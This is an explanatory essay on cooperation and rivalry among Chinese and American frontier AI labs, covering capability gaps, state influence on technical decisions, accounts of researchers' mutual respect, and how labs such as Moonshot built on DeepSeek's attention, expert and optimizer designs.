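# Cooperation and rivalry among frontier AI labs, and who sets their technical direction

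## What are the norms and the technical decisions in question?

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 almost all such labs are in the United States or China. They compete for researchers, customers and computing power, but they also read one another's papers, copy one another's designs and sometimes buy one another's products. These relations may affect what the labs build, how carefully they test it and what they publish. Governments care about the same choices and can use money, permits and chips to influence them.

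The comparison between China and the United States became prominent in May 2026, when the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert toured most of the leading Chinese labs and wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that rivals there showed each other more respect than he was used to at home. Another visitor on the trip warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying hard to look good.

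### The labs and where they stand

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. All three released new flagships within a ten-day period in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service or its partners. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February. Meta became known in the field for Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta's current family is Muse.

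The order among these five changes quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ranked Meta third among all labs and Google behind xAI and two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Zhipu. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached first place and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

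In China more companies can build competitive models, and some have unlikely origins, as Gul described in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, and TikTok's creator, ByteDance, makes Doubao. The startup Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and another startup, MiniMax, makes the M series. These six are the companies usually listed, but Tencent, Baidu, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also train their own models. Most of these companies publish the weights of at least some strong models. In May, Lambert considered ByteDance the only closed frontier lab in China, though Alibaba has since kept its newest flagship closed. The six leading Chinese AI companies together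 earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on what is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on a single day, 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. This three-month gap is based on one index and applies only to open-weight models.

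Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is gloomier about China. It forecasts a possible gap of nine months as US chip rules tighten and American labs make distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. The article also treats Barry's estimate of six to seven months, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, as general, though it covers only cybersecurity tasks.

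Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months, its writer's personal estimate, to Epoch AI's figure of seven. Public benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model that was trained on their questions. To avoid this, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, wrote its own software-engineering test, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6. Three to seven months is a fair range for publicly available models, and the true gap between the labs is likely somewhat larger.

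US and Chinese labs differ much more in computing power than in capability. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US labs have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should give the US labs a lead of about thirteen months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, though the evidence for that figure is thin.

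### How a lab makes a model

A large language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the parameters. The lab runs an enormous body of text through the network and, after each batch, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

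L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A token that the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave one tenth adds 2.30. To lower the average over a large enough body of text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

After pretraining, a network can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Engineers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks are set in environments, such as a copy of a software project with tests that a correct repair must pass. Lambert had heard secondhand of American labs paying more than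 $10 million for a single environment. His Chinese hosts told him that they often build their own because the ones sold in China are poor.

Deployment is the last stage. The lab runs the model for users, sets a price, adds safeguards that block some requests and decides who gets access.

Musk's account of the unreleased Grok 4.8 shows the stages of development in order. On 10 November 2026, Musk said that xAI had finished pretraining the model and was in the middle of reinforcement learning, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He said engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the fine-tuning data and had rewritten much of the supporting software, and that a limited rollout would follow within days.

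Labs make choices all along this path, and some are harder to undo than others. A lab may have to pay for another pretraining run to change the basic design of its network, but it can change a price or a safeguard in an afternoon.

### Four kinds of decision

Architecture is the design of the network: its layers, its attention method (the way it relates each token to earlier ones), and how it divides and uses its parameters. A shortage of computing power drove the design of MiniMax's M4, which came out in December 2026. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, called the shortage the biggest constraint and said the team responded with an attention method in which only about 0.2 percent of the data enters the calculation. His account appears in *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stories of technical self-reliance, but he had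 little to gain by admitting a shortage.

Research direction is the choice of which methods, abilities and problems a lab devotes its staff and computing power to. Lambert describes the whole field moving within a few years from enlarging mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, to reinforcement learning, and then to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Labs still choose different priorities within such a trend. Tencent, for example, worked on making its Hy4 model invent fewer facts, and cut the rate from 15.76 to 5.45 percent. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* uses arithmetic to show why this is attractive for agents. If each of twenty steps has an independent 15 percent chance of failing, the agent completes the task with probability 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent. If the chance of failure is 5 percent, the probability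 rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

Decisions about safety testing include which dangers to look for, how long to test, whether to let outsiders check, and whether a bad result can delay a launch. Tests can reveal abilities that are both useful and dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS. A list of such flaws is useful to both the browser's defenders and its attackers.

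The lab then decides whether and how to release the model. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is available to organisations that pass a check. For Chinese labs, the main release question has been whether to publish weights, and a lab's answer can change within a few months. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which it had never done for a model in its top series. In November it released the successor, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model.

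A lab can publish a model's weights while keeping its training methods secret. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, study and modify the model, but the weights do not include the training data or the code that produced them. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code and made only four fully open source.

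### Collaborative and competitive norms

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people in a field uphold through praise, blame and the choice of whom to work with. Under collaborative norms, researchers respect their peers at rival labs, publish what they learn, credit the ideas they borrow and help with shared problems. They may also informally swap technical knowledge with people at other companies, which economists call know-how trading. Competitive norms favour keeping secrets, disparaging rivals' work, poaching their staff and racing to release first.

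A lab can admire a rival's work while competing with it. When a user asked Musk how Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He also predicted that Grok 5 should overtake it within two or three months.

Conduct alone is a poor guide to norms, since rivals often have commercial reasons to deal with each other even without goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has feuded with Musk for years. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to a coding tool that SpaceX owns, because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. By December the two companies had a new agreement with stronger protections, and OpenAI's models stayed in the product, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Motives are also mixed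 when labs release open weights. Lambert found that Chinese labs do so partly to support other developers and partly because outside users help them improve their models, and he could not fully separate the two.

### A scale of state influence

The scale below ranks the influence governments can have on the four kinds of decision, from none to a direct order.

1. **No role.** The lab decides alone. Lambert met no hint that China's top leadership influences technical decisions about models. This is weak evidence of absence, since a visitor on a short trip would be among the last to hear of such influence.
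2. **General encouragement.** The government declares a goal and cheers the labs on. The White House, for example, titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".
3. **Money.** The government gives grants, cheap loans or investment. State ownership belongs here too: China Telecom, a state-controlled operator, trained its Xing4.1-Preview model on 8,192 Huawei chips.
4. **Purchases and permits.** A ministry buys a lab's products, or an office speeds up its paperwork. Lambert reports that Beijing neighbourhoods compete to house technology companies, and infers that their help almost certainly includes easier permits.
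5. **Control of inputs.** The government decides who gets chips, electricity or data. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts, and in late 2026 it tightened the rules on renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia.
6. **Binding technical orders.** The government tells a lab what to build, how to build it or whether to release it. Some US senators called in 2026 for ByteDance to shut down its video generator Seedance. Their call bound nobody, but an order to the same effect would belong on this step.

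State steering is the use of funding, purchases, permits or control of inputs to change what is cheap or possible for a lab, while leaving the technical choice to the lab. A state mandate is a binding order to the lab. Export controls count as steering because they bind chip sellers but don't prescribe a design to the labs that can't get the chips.

A foreign government can also influence a lab's technical decisions. American chip policy may have changed Chinese models more than any instruction from Beijing has, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A higher step doesn't always mean a larger effect, either. An order to do what a lab had already planned changes nothing, while a chip shortage can force a lab to redesign its network.

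Each decision also needs its own place on the scale, because a government with no role in architecture may still control release. This makes broad judgments hard to place. For example, Stanford HAI judges that government support has played a substantial role in China's open-weight models, but is not the only cause of their success. The place of that judgment on the scale could shift by several steps depending on whether the support consisted of speeches, subsidies or scarce chips.

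## Do Chinese labs respect one another more than American labs do?

They probably do, at least in how researchers talk about their rivals. But nearly all the evidence comes from the tour Lambert made with other writers and engineers in late April and early May 2026. A reader who claims to work at one of the labs has since replied that the visitors missed the hostility. There is also plenty of evidence that Chinese labs compete hard, whatever they think of each other.

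### What Lambert heard

Lambert, who trains open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, wrote in Interconnects that China's language-model community felt far more like an ecosystem than "battling tribes". He had visited Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi, Tsinghua University, 01.ai and Ant Group, most of them within 36 hours. He reported hearing nothing but respect for peers in many off-the-record conversations. In the United States, he wrote, conflict surfaces quickly once lab members speak off the record.

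The labs admired DeepSeek for its taste in research and feared ByteDance because its Doubao model was popular. Lambert thinks DeepSeek sets the technical direction but is poorly placed to win the market, which may make it easier to admire. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) put DeepSeek's staff at about 300, fewer than ten of them on the business side. ByteDance has a far larger commercial operation and runs its own data centres, while the startups pay retail prices for cloud computing.

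Labs admired DeepSeek, but some also criticized it. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview Shao published, Lambert recalled that some labs found the techniques in DeepSeek's V4, released as the group arrived, more complicated than necessary.

### His explanations, and some others

Lambert's explanation begins with students, who were many of the core contributors at every lab he visited. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that these "interns" are mostly PhD students who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data and computing power as employees. The labs want fresh ideas, and the universities don't have enough computing power for students to test them on campus. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. He thinks students arrive with few fixed beliefs about what should work and will do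 dull tasks if that improves the model.

Lambert also saw less personal ambition among Chinese researchers. A lab that combines hundreds of small improvements has to shelve some clever people's work, and he thinks Chinese researchers accept this more easily. He contrasted this with two rumours about US labs. One was that internal politics brought down Meta's Llama organisation, and the other was that a lab had to pay off a top researcher who kept complaining that his idea was not in the final model. Lambert did not vouch for the second story, and he later told Shao that such anecdotes are mostly storytelling devices.

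The last cause Lambert gives is that China has no counterpart to the big American podcasts that turn scientists into celebrities. A reader replied that the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun does much the same in Chinese. Lambert later named Luo Fuli, who works on Xiaomi's models, as the nearest thing China has to a star researcher.

Even if all of this is true, it mostly explains why researchers might get along within a lab. A modest student can still despise a rival lab, and both of Lambert's American stories are about people fighting their own colleagues. Credit may explain respect between labs, since researchers who share credit with a team have less reason to belittle similar work elsewhere than those whose careers depend on being known as the inventor of something. That is plausible, but Lambert doesn't make this argument, and none of his examples test it.

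Lambert noticed another kind of restraint among Chinese researchers, who rarely offered opinions about AI's effects on society. He first explained this as extreme humility, then amended the passage to attribute it to their upbringing and education. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, rejects temperament as the explanation. *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026) argues that in China the state decides what the technology is for, so researchers learn that questions about its social effects are not theirs to answer.

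Wang and Xu both report that researchers at different labs defined artificial general intelligence in almost the same sentence, saying it would arrive when AI could replace them. Wang took this as a sign that they knew what to leave unsaid in front of Westerners who might write it down. Researchers that cautious in discussing the future of AI could well be cautious in discussing other labs, so what they say may not show how much they respect one another.

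Money may also be a factor. White found that ordinary researchers in China earn far less than their American counterparts, and he thinks this makes hiring less mercenary. One of Lambert's readers blamed American venture capital, which he thinks funds monopolies and so makes every contest zero-sum.

Chinese labs are also tied together by ownership. Alibaba and Tencent both hold stakes in MiniMax, and Meituan's venture arm led a $2 billion investment in Moonshot. In April 2026 Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly negotiating to invest in DeepSeek as well, according to ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). A startup has good reason not to insult a company that owns part of it or may soon invest in it. Ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google owns part of Anthropic, and American labs are still said to quarrel more than Chinese ones.

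### The other travellers

Most others who wrote about relations between the labs agree with Lambert that the labs respect one another, but they say more about the rivalry. White, who heads AI technology at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, found admiration for DeepSeek and no jealousy. He also spent evenings at which researchers from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Ant sat at the same table. Those dinners are better evidence of respect than compliments in meetings, because people who loathe each other seldom eat together.

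Yet White also calls the competition between Chinese labs fierce and "occasionally brutal". He heard of two teams at one company that were working on the same problem, refused to show each other their intermediate results, and were racing to have better numbers at the next internal demonstration. This closely resembles the office politics that Lambert considers typical of American labs.

Wang found an unusual amount of mutual respect among Chinese labs. She also found competition and some drama, though nothing on the scale of the feud between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Almost every team she met admitted in some form to being scared of ByteDance's Doubao. Xu likewise says that researchers feared ByteDance's research division more than any other lab.

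These accounts agree less than they seem to, because each writer drew a different comparison with America. Lambert compared what researchers say in private. Wang drew his comparison with two famous chief executives. White was thinking of status games inside American labs, which he found far less visible in China. All three could be right, and Chinese labs, as organisations, might still treat each other no better than American labs do.

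Nor do several travellers amount to several independent witnesses. They shared most of an itinerary, heard many of the same answers in the same rooms and commented on each other's drafts. Statisticians have a formula for how much information such overlapping observations contain:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of observers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If five travellers' errors correlate at 0.8, the travellers count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent observers. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but the true value is unlikely to be low.

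One of Lambert's readers, who visited Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in late 2025, offered a more independent view in a comment on Interconnects. The reader wrote that most of the entrepreneurs there named other Chinese startups, not American ones, as their main competitors, but that there was still real respect among them.

### What a visitor could not see

Lambert told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings, and three to five at Alibaba. Some researchers' managers attended too. He pointed out that an American company would do the same, and that the group was let in because Chinese labs are trying to win over Western audiences. Wang noticed that most of the labs showed their guests screenshots of Musk or Nvidia's Jensen Huang praising a Chinese model.

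Some of the conversations took place over pizza or in hotel lobbies, and others in conference rooms so formal that Xu felt like a foreign dignitary. Kai Williams's *A big lesson of my China visit*, in Understanding AI, describes the group crowding into a room to question several Moonshot researchers at once. A researcher with a low opinion of a competitor is unlikely to share it in front of colleagues and a dozen foreign writers.

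The visitors also held back. Xu's group avoided asking about smuggled chips because they didn't want to be rude guests. Lambert has said that he was building a coalition. He wants technical people in both countries to avoid vitriol, and he needs the labs to keep talking to him. His comparison is uneven even if he reported accurately what he heard, because he hears gossip at home as an insider, but was visiting China for the first time and relied on colleagues who spoke Mandarin.

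Alex Colville, another traveller, wrote in Lingua Sinica that he usually met only a few people at each company and could not tell whether they were typical. He also found that one of the hosts had anonymously told *The Beijing News* that Chinese labs had more practical experience than their visitors, leading American companies aside, and that the trip was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Such tours continued after May. In August the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) described foreign guests at a Shanghai research institute and treated such visits as part of a contest for soft power.

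The most direct challenge to Lambert came from a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs he had named. In a comment on Interconnects, the reader wrote that "tribalism between Chinese labs is real", and that Lambert may have missed it because people did not want to show it to a visitor. Nobody has confirmed the reader's identity, and this is one person's opinion. But the reader added that the tribalism is probably less dramatic than in some US labs. This is the best support for Lambert's claim, because it comes from someone who was trying to correct him.

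The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI joked about the essay. In a reader's translation, it wrote that China's language-model scene was "basically paradise" to Lambert, and that the American labs were in something like primitive tribal warfare. Chinese readers seem to have found the contrast a little too simple.

### Four model builders on a public stage

The labs' leaders have also praised each other in front of a Chinese audience. On 10 January 2026, well before the tour, a summit organised by a Tsinghua University laboratory put four prominent figures on one panel: Tang Jie of Zhipu, which had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange; Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen; Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent; and Yang Qiang, an academic. Geopolitechs published a transcript in *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

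The tone was friendly. Yao complained that Chinese labs are obsessed with benchmarks, but said DeepSeek was an exception that asks what the right thing to do is. When he listed AI tools that people in China should learn, he named Claude, Kimi and Zhipu, but nothing made by Tencent. Lin teased Yao that Tencent might soon show some "Shunyu DNA". Tang praised Lin, Yao and the Kimi team at Moonshot for betting on uncertain futures.

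Panellists tend to be polite to each other at public events, and Tang, as a Tsinghua professor, was close to being the host of this one. Still, it's hard to imagine Musk and Altman being as polite on a panel together.

Tang also described how rivalry had changed what his lab worked on. Zhipu was among the first in China to launch a chat system, in 2023, but by then a dozen other large models were on the market and none of them drew as many users as expected. He said the chat wars were over once DeepSeek emerged. After an internal debate at the beginning of 2025, Zhipu decided to commit fully to coding. So a lab can speak well of a competitor and still change its research direction to avoid competing with it. Labs have less to compete over when they specialize, and Shao sees a wider pattern of this kind, with Zhipu concentrating on coding, MiniMax on models that handle several media and ByteDance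 on video.

Yao also said that US labs can differ more from each other in research culture than they do from Chinese labs. If he's right, a visitor's opinion of "American labs" depends heavily on which ones the visitor knows.

### Chinese rivalry on the record

Chinese labs do fight over prices, staff and money. In May 2024 DeepSeek, which is widely admired, started a price war by releasing a model priced far below its competitors' models. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one Qwen model by 97 percent, and Baidu had made two of its models free. The price war hurt most of the other labs.

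Chinese researchers told Lambert that their talent wars were very similar to those in the United States. People often move between labs, and many go wherever the mood is best. Luo came to Xiaomi from DeepSeek. Lin had left Qwen by May and is now building a company in Beijing, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Boarding*. Shao described Lin's departure as part of a break-up of Qwen's open-source effort, but Lambert thought the turnover at Qwen was different in kind from the collapse of the Llama team. Departures are weak evidence about respect, because people leave over pay, strategy or a wish to be their own boss, and a rival who hires them may think highly of the lab that trained them.

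In July 2025 Huawei denied copying a competitor after an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted an analysis of Huawei's Pangu Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. The analysis treated the statistical pattern of a model's attention parameters as a fingerprint. A model trained from another lab's finished weights should keep much of their pattern, while one trained from random values should develop a different one. The analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and Zhang (2025) reports that it also cited a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

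Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had its own architectural innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder noted that the anonymous analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

The copyright notice shows that Huawei's team reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common with open-source software and doesn't establish where the weights came from. The correlation is harder to dismiss, but a high figure means little unless we know how high it is between models known to be unrelated. The episode is weaker evidence about relations between labs than it looks, because the accuser claimed to be a student and did not speak for Alibaba. It does show that a Chinese lab took enough pride in its originality to answer an anonymous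 post within a day.

The contest for money may strain relations further. DeepSeek's first outside funding round valued it at about $59 billion, roughly twice Moonshot's valuation and more than three times MiniMax's, but well below Zhipu's, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. China AI Dispatch's *The Inversion* reports that the Chinese business outlet 36kr cited estimates in May that fewer than five Chinese labs will still be independently funded by the end of 2027. Lambert also expects consolidation. The visitors arrived during a boom, when investors were funding everybody and it was easy for labs to be generous about their peers.

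### American feuds, and who is having them

The best-known quarrels among American labs are mostly between chief executives. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024. In September 2025 his lab, xAI, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away xAI's engineers to get trade secrets. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced plans for ads in its chatbot, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking the idea, and Altman publicly called the campaign "clearly dishonest".

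A few men with a shared history account for most of this. Two of OpenAI's main rivals grew out of disputes within OpenAI. One is Anthropic, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, started with several colleagues after they left OpenAI. Those disputes might have been just as bitter in any country. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, keeps a low profile. Chinese executives may also have more to lose from a public fight because the government considers their industry strategic, though this is a guess.

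Large pay offers have made American hiring more hostile. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, but White also mentions American packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A lab has reason to resent a competitor that can spend that much on one person, and to keep quiet about who its best people are.

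None of this is much evidence of how ordinary researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regard each other. Lambert's remark about flying sparks concerns researchers, and he knows many of them, but he gives no names, examples or numbers. There is at least one public counterexample. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US Defense Department. They may have been defending a principle more than a competitor, but they took a public risk to support a company their employers were competing with.

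Within one country, researchers at rival labs can therefore be on good terms while their executives are not, or the reverse. On present evidence, the difference between China and the United States looks large among chief executives. It is probably smaller among researchers, where the evidence is mainly Lambert's word and a concession by his anonymous critic.

### What better evidence would look like

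Researchers can study Chinese labs without being invited to visit. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* uses advertisements from six Chinese AI companies to infer what the companies lack and what they hope to build. Job advertisements are better evidence of skills than of attitudes, but the same approach would work with other records.

Career histories would show where people go when they leave a lab. Suppose 40 people leave lab A for other frontier labs in the same country, and lab B makes a quarter of those labs' hires. If people chose without regard to friendships or feuds, about ten of the 40 should end up at lab B. If only two do, the ratio of actual to expected moves is 0.2, and something is keeping people away, possibly the law. China allows employers to bar some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, while California, where most American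 labs are based, doesn't enforce such clauses. A fair comparison would have to allow for this difference before treating a low ratio as a sign of hostility.

One could test whether labs credit one another by looking at their citations. A simple count would favour Chinese labs, because they publish more of their methods and so give each other more to cite. It would be better to take methods that a lab is known to have borrowed and count how often its technical reports name the rival that invented them.

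Measuring the attitudes themselves would require an anonymous survey, run by an outside body, with the same questions in both countries. Fear of exposure might still distort the answers, but a list experiment can address that. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and one sensitive statement, such as "I would be pleased if a rival lab's next model failed." If the average is 2.1 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, about 30 percent of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, yet nobody can tell which ones. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error is about ten percentage points. That would take 400 researchers in each country, which is more people than DeepSeek employs.

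## How do labs build on one another's architectures?

Chinese labs openly take designs from one another. In their technical reports, they name the rival whose design they used, list what they changed and often show the tests behind their choice. These reports are firmer evidence than what researchers tell visitors about their rivals, because anyone can download the models and inspect the design. The tests are harder to check, since each lab ran its own and few outsiders could afford to repeat them.

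Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's latent attention, and Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. The Muon optimizer originated outside the big labs and reached DeepSeek through Moonshot. The leading American labs publish much less about their designs, so their borrowing from one another is visible mainly in their products.

### Latent attention and the memory it saves

When a language model writes, each attention layer computes a query for the newest token and compares it with a key for every earlier token. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the layer's output. Each layer has many heads, which run this process in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The model stores keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. For a long text, this cache can become too large to fit in the chip's memory.

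One way to shrink the cache is to have several heads share keys and values, but that costs some quality, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek introduced another way with its V2 model in 2024, multi-head latent attention, and used it again in V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps. A learned matrix compresses the token's vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, into a short vector c of 512. Other learned matrices then rebuild a key and a value for each head i:

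c = Wᴰh,  kᵢ = Wᵢᴷc,  vᵢ = Wᵢⱽc

The model stores only c, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position and serve all the heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value would have 128 numbers. Per token and per layer, that gives:

- Ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers
- Latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers
- Ratio: 32,768 / 576 ≈ 57

V3 has 61 layers and accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need about 524 gigabytes of memory for a text of that length, while latent attention needs about 9. Each H800 chip that DeepSeek used to train V3 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

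But the factor of 57 overstates the practical saving, because many large models already shared keys and values among heads. In a common version with eight shared sets, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token, about 3.6 times as many as with latent attention. That saving is still useful to a company that serves many users on few chips.

DeepSeek's V3 combines latent attention with a mixture of experts. In all but the first three layers, a small router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight, while a shared expert handles every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, whose engineers cite Google's GShard as an example of the traditional form. Their version uses smaller experts and adds the shared one.

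### What Moonshot changed

DeepSeek published the V3 report in December 2024. About two months later, in February 2025, Moonshot released Moonlight, a small model with a similar architecture. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, and Moonshot described it in its Kimi announcement as a scaled-up Moonlight.

Moonshot openly copied from DeepSeek-V3's architecture when it designed Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the design as similar to DeepSeek-V3 and includes a table comparing the two. Both models have 61 layers, token vectors of 7,168 numbers, and experts of the same size, and both pick eight experts per token and add a shared one. Two teams with similar chips and budgets could independently choose latent attention, but it would be odd for both to choose 61 layers.

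Moonshot gave K2 64 attention heads, half the 128 that DeepSeek had used. DeepSeek had chosen about twice as many heads as layers to make better use of its chips' memory bandwidth. Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, which means reading very long texts, and at 128K tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would raise the computation needed to run the model by 83 percent. To measure the benefit of extra heads, the team trained pairs of small models at four computing budgets, one with as many heads as layers and one with twice as many. Doubling the heads lowered the loss on unseen text by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent. Halving the heads saves computation but doesn't shrink the cache, because in latent attention all heads use the same stored numbers.

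Moonshot also raised the number of experts from 256 in DeepSeek-V3 to 384 in K2, while still using eight at a time. It measures sparsity as total experts divided by active ones, which gives 32 for V3 and 48 for K2. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, a model with sparsity 48 reached the same loss with 1.15 times less computation than one with sparsity 32, and 1.69 times less than one with sparsity 8. But the added experts make the model larger and harder to run across many chips. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 54 percent more than V3.

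These tests are sensible but small. The largest training run in the head experiment used 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and K2's pretraining used more than 3,000 times as many. Moonshot assumed the pattern would hold at K2's scale. K2's success doesn't prove that it did, since nobody trained a full-size K2 with 128 heads for comparison.

### Muon's route to DeepSeek

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the step size for each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. Muon takes the running average of recent updates, M, which can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the update's strength in each direction. It then replaces M with UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If M had strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, both would become 1, so the stronger direction would no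 longer dominate the weaker one.

Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes a strength σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, one round turns a strength of 0.8 into 1.6 − 0.768 + 0.164, or about 0.996. A strength of exactly 1 stays at 1.

In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claimed more than 30 percent better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns as much from fewer examples. Their evidence came from very small models. They list a speed record for matching the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and another for training an image classifier in 2.6 seconds on one chip, down from 3.3 seconds.

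It was not clear that Muon would work on a large language model. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), working for Moonshot, added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters so that they don't grow too large, and adjusted the size of the update for each matrix. They estimated that with these changes Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot also released the code, and Jordan and colleagues now list Moonshot's use of Muon among the optimizer's accomplishments.

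At K2's scale, the raw scores from comparing queries with keys grew very large, which can make training unstable enough to fail. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, they passed 1,000. Many labs prevent this by normalizing the queries and keys, but Moonshot couldn't because latent attention never computes its full keys when the model runs. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks each head's highest score after every update and shrinks that head's query and key parameters if the score is above 100. A score of 400, for example, is four times too high, so QK-Clip in effect halves both the queries and the keys, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss.

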